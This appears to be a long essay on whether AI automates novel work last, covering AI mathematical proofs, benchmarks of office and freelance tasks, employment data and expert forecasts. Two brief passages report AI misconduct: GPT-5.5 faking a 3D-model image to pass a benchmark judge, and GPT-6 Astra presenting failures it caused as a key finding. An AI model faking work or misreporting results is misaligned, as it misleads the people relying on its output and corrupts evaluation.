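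Checks of this kind don't explain why a result is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A few months earlier, Buzzard had told Fortune that understanding a result means making it fit in your brain, so that you could work it out again from the idea. His example was the claim that 131 times 137 is four million, which you can reject without a calculator because the product of two odd numbers is never even.

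De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that the Lean code is not really a proof because a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. That is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it changes the task. Riemann asked whether a statement is true, and the code settles that. Anyone who counts human understanding as part of the task can say that AI had only half finished it in November.

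People started on the other half within days, mostly with AI. McBurnett lists a version of the proof that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut to about 300,000 lines, a 265-page exposition that AI models wrote under Michael Rubinstein's direction, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, who states which steps he takes on trust. Rubinstein's own checks also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines. The company Axiom extended the method to related functions for whole families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems hold. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded in to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December.

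Before the proof appeared, Tao had argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. He called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly. Explaining a proof well is not quite an imitation task, but it requires less novelty than finding one. If Tao is right, AI learned to prove famous theorems before it learned to explain them as well as a good lecturer, the reverse of the order that the strong version of the claim predicts.

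### Designing proteins

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this work, and some of those helped here by supplying sequences and choosing candidates. In laboratory tests on five target molecules, about 11% of the designs bound to the intended one, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

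An 11% success rate is useful when the tests are affordable. If every design had an independent 11% chance of working, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. In practice, the chances will differ between targets, and designs for the same target will tend to fail together. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine. These proteins are new but of a familiar type, and experiments confirmed them, as a proof checker confirms a proof.

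### Is discovery speeding up?

A list of famous results can't show whether discovery as a whole is speeding up. METR's August 2026 survey, which found the sharpest acceleration in software vulnerabilities, compared the pace before and after January 2026 in as many fields as it could find records for. Its figures for vulnerabilities include these:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | Of these, credited to AI |
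|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

The Microsoft figure is about two and a half times the 2025 rate, but only 1.3% of the 2026 flaws have an AI credit. Either companies rarely record AI's role or something else caused much of the increase. More disclosed flaws also don't mean proportionally more danger. In the first half of 2026, disclosed flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while those that attackers are known to have used rose only 10%.

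The signs were weaker in mathematics. Monthly preprints in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of preprints doesn't measure discoveries. In 2026, AI had helped solve three of the long-standing open problems on METR's lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from a list of 18 that Stephen Smale published in 1998. The other two came from Ben Green's list of 100, where people had been solving just under two a year.

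Progress in optimisation showed no clear change. The chess engine Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model in only one update, which made it 0.6% faster. The record in a well-known text-compression contest had stood since October 2023. In a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but past records had fallen by similar amounts.

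METR used AI agents to collect and analyse the data and warned that mistakes probably remained. Optimisation may also have sped up in private, since laboratories can keep faster training methods secret.

The finding for mathematics is already out of date. METR counted five solved problems on Smale's list, four of them from before 2026. Including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which are also on the list, AI helped to settle three of the 18 problems between July and November, compared with four settled by any means in the previous 28 years. These numbers are small, and laboratories chose the problems because they were famous, but "some acceleration" now looks too cautious.

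### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why AI discoveries come in bursts. Undiscovered improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. An AI model picks quickly but can reach only the lowest share of them, *λ*. If people and AI agents find apples at rates *r_H* and *r_A*, and someone spends *x_H* on people and *x_A* on agents, the share of apples left is

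*λe*^(−*r_H x_H* − *r_A x_A*) + (1 − *λ*)*e*^(−*r_H x_H*).

The first part is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose there are 100 apples, and agents can reach only half of them but pick ten times as fast as people for the same money (*r_A* = 1 and *r_H* = 0.1). After five units of spending, agents working alone leave 50 apples and people working alone leave 61. After ten units, the agents still leave 50 because they can't reach the rest, while people leave 37.

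Someone with money for both should start with agents and switch to people when an extra unit buys equally many apples from either. That happens at

*x_A* = (1/*r_A*) · ln[*λ*(*r_A* − *r_H*) / ((1 − *λ*)*r_H*)],

which is ln 9, or about 2.2 units, in the example. By then the agents have picked 44 of the 50 apples they can reach. If a better model arrives that can reach 70, and later one that can reach 90, the same rule gives a fresh burst each time. The table assumes that people pick nothing in between:

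| Apples the model can reach | Still unpicked within its reach on arrival | Picked before people become the better buy | Total picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| 70 | 26 | 22 | 67 |
| 90 | 23 | 22 | 89 |

Running the same model twice produces much less than twice the result. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in April 2026 that agents could improve well-studied programs by as much as a professional would in a week to a month before stalling. In one experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent spent two days trying about 700 changes to a small language model's training and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy described them as real improvements but not groundbreaking research.

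They also quote Tao, who compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air. In a mountain range, they quickly reach the tops of all the lowest walls, then make little progress until a better machine comes along. When he said this, AI had helped with about fifty Erdős problems and around six hundred remained. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that the Riemann proof is different. Before it, one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named this problem in advance, more than any other, as the sign to watch for.

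The apple-picking model can account for the Riemann proof by saying that the newest systems reach higher. This is a weak explanation, because Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever an agent can pick. Height has no fixed connection with novelty in their model, so it predicts bursts of discoveries but not which problems will be solved first. They also assume that solving one problem never makes another solvable, but the path from OpenAI's determinant in October to the proof in November suggests that it sometimes does.

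When AI discovers ways to improve AI, those discoveries can make the next model more capable. Progress then sustains itself only if each gain in capability brings enough further improvements within reach. For example, if each step in capability makes two more improvements possible, and each improvement adds 0.6 of a step, then every step leads to 1.2 more and the gains grow. If each improvement adds only 0.4 of a step, every step leads to 0.8 more and the gains shrink toward zero.

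### Is it only recombination?

Most of these results can be described more modestly, as new combinations of techniques that people invented. *Mathematics and the railway track* (Polemic Paine, 2026) compares existing mathematical knowledge to a box of toy railway track, and a proof to a line built from those pieces between two stations. On this view, the Riemann proof is a very long line made of existing pieces, and AI has not yet invented a new technique.

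The usual reply is that people also mostly recombine existing ideas. Cunningham and Shetty's account of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, offers rare evidence on this because the contest's records show where each improvement came from. Entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Some of the biggest improvements came from existing work: one bundle of known techniques saved 32%, and existing software saved 30%. Of the three human contributions that Cunningham and Shetty single out as deep, one adapted a 2015 pattern from computer vision. The AI entries were shallower, and two typical ones saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. Human work in that contest was therefore deeper than AI work, at least up to April, but the difference was not between inventing and recombining.

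The reply has limits too, because some human work did more than recombine existing ideas. Polemic Paine's own AI chatbot objected to the railway argument by citing Alexander Grothendieck, who gave geometry a new language in the 1960s. But hardly any working mathematician matches that, and Boden thought such transformations rare. If "recombination" is broad enough to cover a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it covers nearly everything that research departments do. The word may still describe AI's work correctly, but it gives no reason to expect that most invention will be automated late.

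The sceptics' case is strongest on new concepts. No result described here is known to have introduced a definition that mathematicians have since adopted. McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks the Riemann proof shows people still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty shows "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, the proof used length to make up for a missing idea, which somebody still has to find.

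But concepts take longer to recognise than theorems. Mathematicians learn how useful a definition is by applying it to problems it was not made for, as happened with the preprint that Bessis could not get published, and the most important AI proofs are only weeks or months old. Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the original Riemann code, which could contain a useful idea that no one has named. The clearest sign of a new concept would be a definition that first appeared in an AI system's work and that mathematicians later needed elsewhere.

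## Why some familiar work is still done by people

People still do most of the work of handling customer complaints, copying articles from one website to another and folding laundry, even though AI systems had proved several famous conjectures by late 2026. If tasks that require novelty are automated last, AI systems should have been able to do this familiar work before they proved the conjectures. Sometimes the machines can't do it well enough, and sometimes employers or customers have other reasons for keeping a person. Only the first reason is relevant to automation dates.

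### Routine and non-routine work

Economists usually study automation task by task, because a technology rarely takes over a whole job. Computers changed most of what a secretary does but did not eliminate the job. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane split tasks into routine ones, which a worker can do by following explicit rules, and non-routine ones, such as solving problems and communicating about complex matters. Bookkeeping and much assembly-line work are routine. They predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make them more useful in non-routine ones. According to a review of automation forecasts by the research organisation Epoch AI, evidence on the demand for labour matched this prediction.

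The distinction worked because programmers had to spell out every step of a task. People can do many things that they can't spell out, such as recognising a face. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox. A model that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rule. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) describes the result as a break with the 2003 picture and cites estimates that put management analysts, lawyers and software engineers among the workers most exposed to AI.

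Non-routine work does not necessarily require invention. Calming an angry customer follows no explicit rules, but thousands of people do it competently every day, so it is an imitation task. When language models began doing work that Autor and his colleagues had classed as non-routine, they provided evidence that unwritten skills can be automated, but very little evidence about novelty.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne came closer to the claim about invention in 2013. They asked AI researchers whether technology could fully automate each of 70 occupations in the near future, then extended the answers to other jobs using nine ratings of what each job demands. The ratings covered perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, which they saw as the barriers to AI. They estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation. Economists who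 repeated the exercise for tasks instead of whole jobs got much lower figures, including 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Under this forecast, jobs that required creativity were safer from automation than jobs that didn't. Thirteen years later, search programs break mathematical records, and fine-tuned models write short passages that trained writers prefer to human ones. The perception and manipulation barrier has held up much better. Frey and Osborne were asking about the near future, and creative work did stay out of AI's reach for most of the following decade, but the forecast was wrong about which barrier would last.

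### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox helps explain why people still do some familiar work. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that machines need fairly little computation for abstract reasoning but an enormous amount for perception and movement. He reasoned that sight and movement feel effortless to us because animals have been evolving them for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and we are not very good at it. Physical skills are also hard for language models because these models learn mostly from text, and people wrote down their mathematics but not their finger movements.

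Doing laundry and wiring a house both produce familiar results, but the conditions are new each time. Every shirt lands in the basket in a different shape, and a robot has to find a corner that may be hidden under a sleeve. An electrician works partly by feel, in walls that differ from one building to the next.

Models have improved quickly at handling objects in simulation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a benchmark in which it controls simulated robot arms, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But mistakes in simulation don't tear real shirts or start fires, and Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, cautions that skill in a simulator doesn't amount to having a fleet of working robots.

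The paradox also appears in office work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave AI agents three of his own tasks in February. The dullest, which takes him about two hours, was copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. Claude couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it read the article one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT's agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

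Ho cites METR's estimates of time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For work that involves looking at a screen and clicking, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figure, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes. But models are improving quickly at this kind of work. By November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use.

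### Call centres

Call centre work involves no manual labour, and language models are built for conversation. Replacing the staff would also save a lot of money. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent.

Global call center employment has fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. In 70 quarterly readings since 2009, it was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. The timing fits AI replacing workers, but 5.3% in nearly three years is a small fall for a job that seems well suited to chatbots. In the Philippines, employment in the industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking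 them*.

One explanation is that the technology is not good enough. The LessWrong essay gives this explanation and mentions companies that dismissed their call centre workers and soon rehired them. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, told Fortune (2026) that AI may not yet be able to do the work.

Other explanations don't depend on the limits of AI. Many callers prefer to talk to a person. Cheaper service can also increase demand, so if AI halves the staff time per call and companies take twice as many calls, they need as many people as before. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that software that reduces language barriers makes it easier to move work abroad. That would help explain why a job can employ fewer people worldwide but more in Manila.

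AI may be affecting young workers first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other work, while employment of experienced workers in those jobs was stable. The losses came mainly in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping someone do it. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest that AI's effect may be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

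Perhaps beginners do the part of a job that manuals cover, while their older colleagues know things nobody has written down. But companies find it easier to leave a job unfilled than to lay someone off, so the employment figures would look much the same even if AI could do both kinds of work equally well.

### Thousands of office tasks

Tests of AI on office work avoid this confusion between ability and hiring. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026), is the broadest. The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They turned 6,648 of these tasks into 12,078 concrete examples and had five models, from a pool of 41, answer each one. People with experience of the work then rated the answers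 from 1 to 9 from a manager's point of view. A score of 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits.

Sixty percent of the answers scored 7 or more. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

The result that matters most here concerns length. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person *T* minutes:

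ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀ *T*

This gives a 63% chance of success on a one-hour task, 57% on a ten-hour task and 50% on a hundred-hour task. So making a task ten times as long lowers the models' chance of success by only six or seven percentage points.

METR's earlier work on programming and research tasks found that success declined much more steeply with task length, with a slope of about −1.08 compared with −0.27 in the MIT study. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on a task, METR's slope implies 34% on one that takes ten times as long, and the MIT slope implies 53%. Mertens and colleagues calculated that raters would typically have to misjudge how long tasks take by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap, and they think the kind of task is a likelier reason. A program with one wrong line may not run, but a market report with one weak paragraph is still usable. Length therefore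 matters much more when every step depends on the last, as in a proof, than in ordinary office work.

The results by occupation don't follow novelty either:

| Type of work (text-based tasks only) | Usable without edits | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
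| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Legal work, which relies heavily on precedent, scores lowest, though its score rests on only 600 ratings. Scientists' tasks score about the same as accountants', and artists' tasks score slightly higher. Clerical work scores higher than art, but the art tasks take more than four times as long. Repair work scores highest because the test covers only its text tasks, such as writing up an electrician's fault report, and leaves out physical work such as pulling cable, which people still have to do.

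In some ways, these numbers overstate what AI can do. GPT-4 had already screened out tasks where a language model seemed useless, and every prompt contained all the information the task required. The models were also unreliable, and even the best of 2025 reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* quotes Mertens as warning that a success rate is not the share of tasks that employers can or should automate today.

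### Paid projects and a real office

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) holds models to a higher standard, using 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took over 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000 in total, or about 25 hours and $580 each. A model passes if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's.

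In October 2025 the best system produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. In July, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the figure had reached about 16%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, roughly twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise to 16% came from better test conditions, as each model in the July tests had up to 24 hours per project, professional software and a second agent that criticised its drafts.

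Most of these projects are imitation tasks, since a competent freelancer had already completed every one. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer, so length doesn't explain which ones the models fail. Models finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, though a professional can do both quickly.

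Checking the work was also hard. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the benchmark with Scale AI, built an AI judge and tuned it until it agreed with people about older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom, and it used an image generator to fake the picture that should have come from its 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at the geometry. A developer who used the AI judge to train a system would have been rewarding fakes.

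High scores on these benchmarks would still not mean that AI could replace the freelancers, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* Freelance work seems to be changing more than disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found shifting demand, with larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI.

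Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the best models met 65% of them. They point out that this is a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

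Epoch has partly automated one of these tasks, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. Newer models have not done the other tasks well enough to automate them. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### What predicts the order?

Task length is a weak predictor outside software and mathematics. The other candidates all explain something.

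AI can write in a famous author's style but was slow to learn to operate a web page, because people publish their prose and rarely record their clicks, which leaves less training data for web tasks. The amount of training data explains much less when results can be checked automatically, since AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human examples.

*Unwritten context* is what a new employee picks up in the first few months. Ho said some of the faults in an article Claude drafted arose because Claude didn't know enough about his preferences. But supplying the context doesn't always help. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, and it still produced a cluttered chart that a designer would have simplified.

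*Physical handling* separates laundry and wiring from clerical work very well. It can't explain differences within clerical work.

*The cost of error* affects whether employers adopt a system more than whether the system can do the work. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 5% of cases and saves $5 each time an employer uses it. If a mistake costs $10, the expected loss is 50 cents and the employer should use it. If a mistake costs $10,000, the expected loss is $500 and the employer should not, even though the system is equally capable. Error costs affect automation dates only indirectly. People tend to be very reliable at dangerous jobs, so a machine has to meet a higher standard to match them.

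Gao and Huang had four language models score 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and for the harm a failure could do, then combined the scores into an index of how replaceable each occupation is. Data scientists scored about 0.70, while care work and skilled trades appeared safe. But the formula sets the index to zero for any activity where failure could injure someone, and caps it at 0.3 where failure could lead to a lawsuit, so the safety of care work is partly assumed. The scores also came from small open models of 2024. Experts in law and management rated ambiguous activities as riskier than the models did, which suggests that employers will be slower to automate such work than one would expect from feasibility scores alone.

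There is little workplace evidence on novelty itself. A much-cited 2024 paper on AI in a materials laboratory, by an MIT doctoral student, can't be used as evidence because MIT has disowned it.

### Familiar or new, cheap or costly to check

That leaves novelty and ease of checking. According to verifier's law, ease of checking is the main predictor of automation. The table sorts 14 tasks by both factors. "Cheap to check" means a person or program can quickly and reliably tell whether the result is good. "Done" means AI has matched or beaten skilled people.

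| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | *Done:* graduate-level science questions (2024); a basic chart (2026). *Not done:* copying an article between websites; folding laundry | *Done:* a short passage in a known author's style (2025). *Not done:* a customer's complaint by phone; a bathroom redesign with a 3D model; wiring a house |
| New | *Done:* a larger cap set (2023); a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (2026); a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture (2026) | *Not done:* a medicine that works in patients; a research plan that beats an expert's; a definition that mathematicians adopt |

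AI has done five of the seven tasks that are easy to check and one of the seven that are hard to check. It has done three of the eight familiar tasks and three of the six new ones. Ease of checking therefore separates tasks automated early from those automated late much better than novelty does, and novelty, if anything, goes with earlier automation.

A machine learns a task more easily when it can make attempts quickly and the results are easy to judge, and usually only tasks done on a computer meet both conditions. Anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, but a robot needs time for every attempt and can't make a million of them overnight. Literary imitation is hard to judge, but an author's complete works provide many examples to learn from.

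The table is still weak evidence. If the labels had nothing to do with the outcomes, a split at least this favourable to the tasks labelled cheap would occur by chance about one time in 20. That calculation assumes the tasks were chosen without knowing the outcomes, but anybody who draws up such a list in December 2026 already knows them. Adding more kinds of routine correspondence would make familiar work look more automated, and adding more famous conjectures that AI has not settled would make new work look less so.

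Labelling tasks as easy or hard to check is just as open to hindsight. A defender of verifier's law could move laundry to the hard-to-check column because robot trials are slow, which would improve the split to five of six against one of eight. Science questions are easy to check only because an examiner wrote the answers first. Wiring could get either label, since a tester shows at once whether a socket is live but not whether a joint will work loose in ten years.

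Some entries also mix capability with adoption. Laundry and wiring are listed as not automated mainly because people still do them, but people would still do laundry even if a robot could fold shirts for $50 a basket. The entry for copying an article is based on one researcher's attempts in February, and AI systems have become a good deal better at using computers since then.

Researchers could run a fairer test with the MIT tasks by asking people who haven't seen the scores to label all 6,648 for novelty and for ease of checking, then seeing which label better predicts success. They would have to add tasks that require creating something new to the world, because O*NET describes what people ordinarily do at work.

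## Forecasts that put invention last

Earlier forecasts avoid the hindsight that can bias a list of tasks drawn up in December 2026. Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly asked AI specialists when machines will be able to do particular tasks, and the specialists have usually put the inventive ones near the end.

### What AI researchers expected

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked about 32 milestones, each put to a random group of 24 to 52 people. They used each person's answers to estimate the chance that AI could do the task by any given year, then averaged the estimates. The forecast for each milestone is the number of years until that average reaches 50%.

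The respondents expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in 5.6 years, to handle telephone banking in 8.2 and to write a good high-school history essay in 9.6. They expected three milestones to take much longer: writing a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list (33 years); matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates (33.8); and routinely proving theorems that top journals would publish (43.4). They expected each of the other 29 to take 18 years or less.

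These dates only partly fit the claim about invention. Putnam problems have known solutions, so a contestant produces nothing new to the world, yet the respondents gave the contest a slightly later date than the best-seller. They may have ranked tasks by how hard people find them.

The AI researchers surveyed expected their own work to be automated later still. Their median forecast for an AI that could replace an AI researcher was 80 years away among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because "every task" includes AI research.

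In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. The forecasts put six of them more than ten years away: replicating a machine-learning paper (12 years), working out the laws of a virtual world by experimenting in it (12), wiring a new house (17), writing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference (19), proving publishable theorems (22) and solving a long-unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem (27). All of these except wiring are research tasks. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, 91 answers fell under computing and mathematics and 77 under science, compared with 56 for healthcare and 39 for arts and media.

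The dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116. The order of the forecasts is therefore probably better evidence of what researchers believed than the dates are.

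### Forecasts for a Millennium problem

More recent forecasts focus on the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve one of them or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, while a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and a quarter gave less than 30% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*).

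Those numbers partly reflect the Clay Mathematics Institute's procedures, because the answer counts as yes only if the institute reports a solution. Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven solved by 2025, the process took seven years from publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, a co-author of the panel study, therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

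Mayland also gave weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, announced a solution to that problem in September 2026, close to the date Hassabis had suggested. The panel's question for 2027 will still almost certainly resolve as no. If a journal published the proof in the middle of 2027, Clay could not recognise it before the middle of 2029.

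Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus made similar predictions. In November 2025, those answering *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance. They expected the next solution in September 2031. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) sets a stricter test, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. When 17 forecasters had answered, the median was December 2035. Journals are slow, so if an AI finds a proof before then, the forecast may be off by less than it seems.

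Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis are easier to score, because the main question was when somebody would settle it. A Metaculus page by casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*, listed a median of April 2044 in July 2025, from 65 forecasters. In November 2025, a different question on the site listed December 2059, from 21 forecasters. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that the median was 2035 days before the proof of November 2026, and that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users rarely update their numbers, so forecasters there probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

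The median forecast was 2044, but the middle half of forecast outcomes ranged from June 2030 to February 2075. Forecasters therefore gave just under a one-in-four chance that the problem would be solved before mid-2030, so a single early proof is surprising but not implausible.

People may also have overcorrected. Within a week of the Riemann proof, a real-money market's implied chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

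### Reading the small print

Whether AI has reached a milestone depends on the milestone's exact wording. In the 2023 survey, the system receives a list of long-standing problems and must "solve one without more input from humans". OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes comes close to meeting this. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company started a new model on all six remaining Millennium problems on 1 September and that the model found the proof after about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, so a strict judge could object. The Riemann proof fits the wording less well, because Levent Alpöge guided Claude towards the right approach.

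The milestone for publishable theorems requires a system to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to generate the theorems itself. AI had met the first requirement by October 2026, when OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems, but people had posed those problems. Choosing a statement worth proving is a separate skill, and proof assistants can't check that choice.

The 2023 survey also defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. A task, including a physical one, could therefore be feasible some time before anyone does it. For example, a laboratory might already be able to build a laundry robot that keeps up with a shop worker, but the only practical way to test this is a demonstration.

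### Twelve milestones

The table compares forecasts with outcomes up to early December 2026. "What is new" uses the kinds of novelty described earlier.

| Milestone | Forecast made in | Forecast date | Reached | What is new | Cheap to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 | Input | Yes |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Open | Input | Yes, but trials are slow |
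| Handle telephone banking | 2016 | 2024 | Open | Input | No |
| Write a simple sorting program | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | Input | No |
| Write a best-seller | 2016 | 2049 | Open | Output | No |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | Input | Yes |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2016 | 2059 | 2026, apart from choosing the theorems | Output | Yes |
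| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Open | Input | No |
| Write a conference-quality machine-learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | Unclear | Output | No |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | Output, sometimes method | Yes |
| Settle the Riemann hypothesis | 2025 | 2044 | 2026 | Output and method | Yes |

Some of the dates are judgement calls. The poker date is for Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player poker but never entered the World Series of Poker. The sorting date is for OpenAI's Codex, and the essay date is for GPT-4, though ChatGPT arguably qualified a few months earlier. By late 2025, several systems could solve nearly every problem on a recent Putnam exam. The date for the machine-learning paper is unclear because the standard is the opinion of conference reviewers and outsiders can seldom tell how much a person helped.

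Laundry is at least four years behind forecast and telephone banking at least two, while AI reached the mathematical milestones decades early. A task forecast to take 34 years can arrive early by more years than one forecast to take four, so a fairer measure is the share of the forecast wait that passed before AI did the task. That share was 83% for poker (3 years out of 3.6), 73% for the essay and 61% for the sorting program, compared with 27% for the Putnam, 23% for theorems and 11% for the long-unsolved problem (3 years out of 27). The respondents overestimated the wait for mathematics by a factor of roughly four to nine, and for the other completed tasks by a factor of less than two.

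The forecast error doesn't correlate with novelty. AI reached the Putnam milestone far earlier than forecast even though the competition requires no new result, and it has not yet written a best-seller, which would be a new work. The milestones reached much earlier than forecast are all in mathematics, which a computer can check easily.

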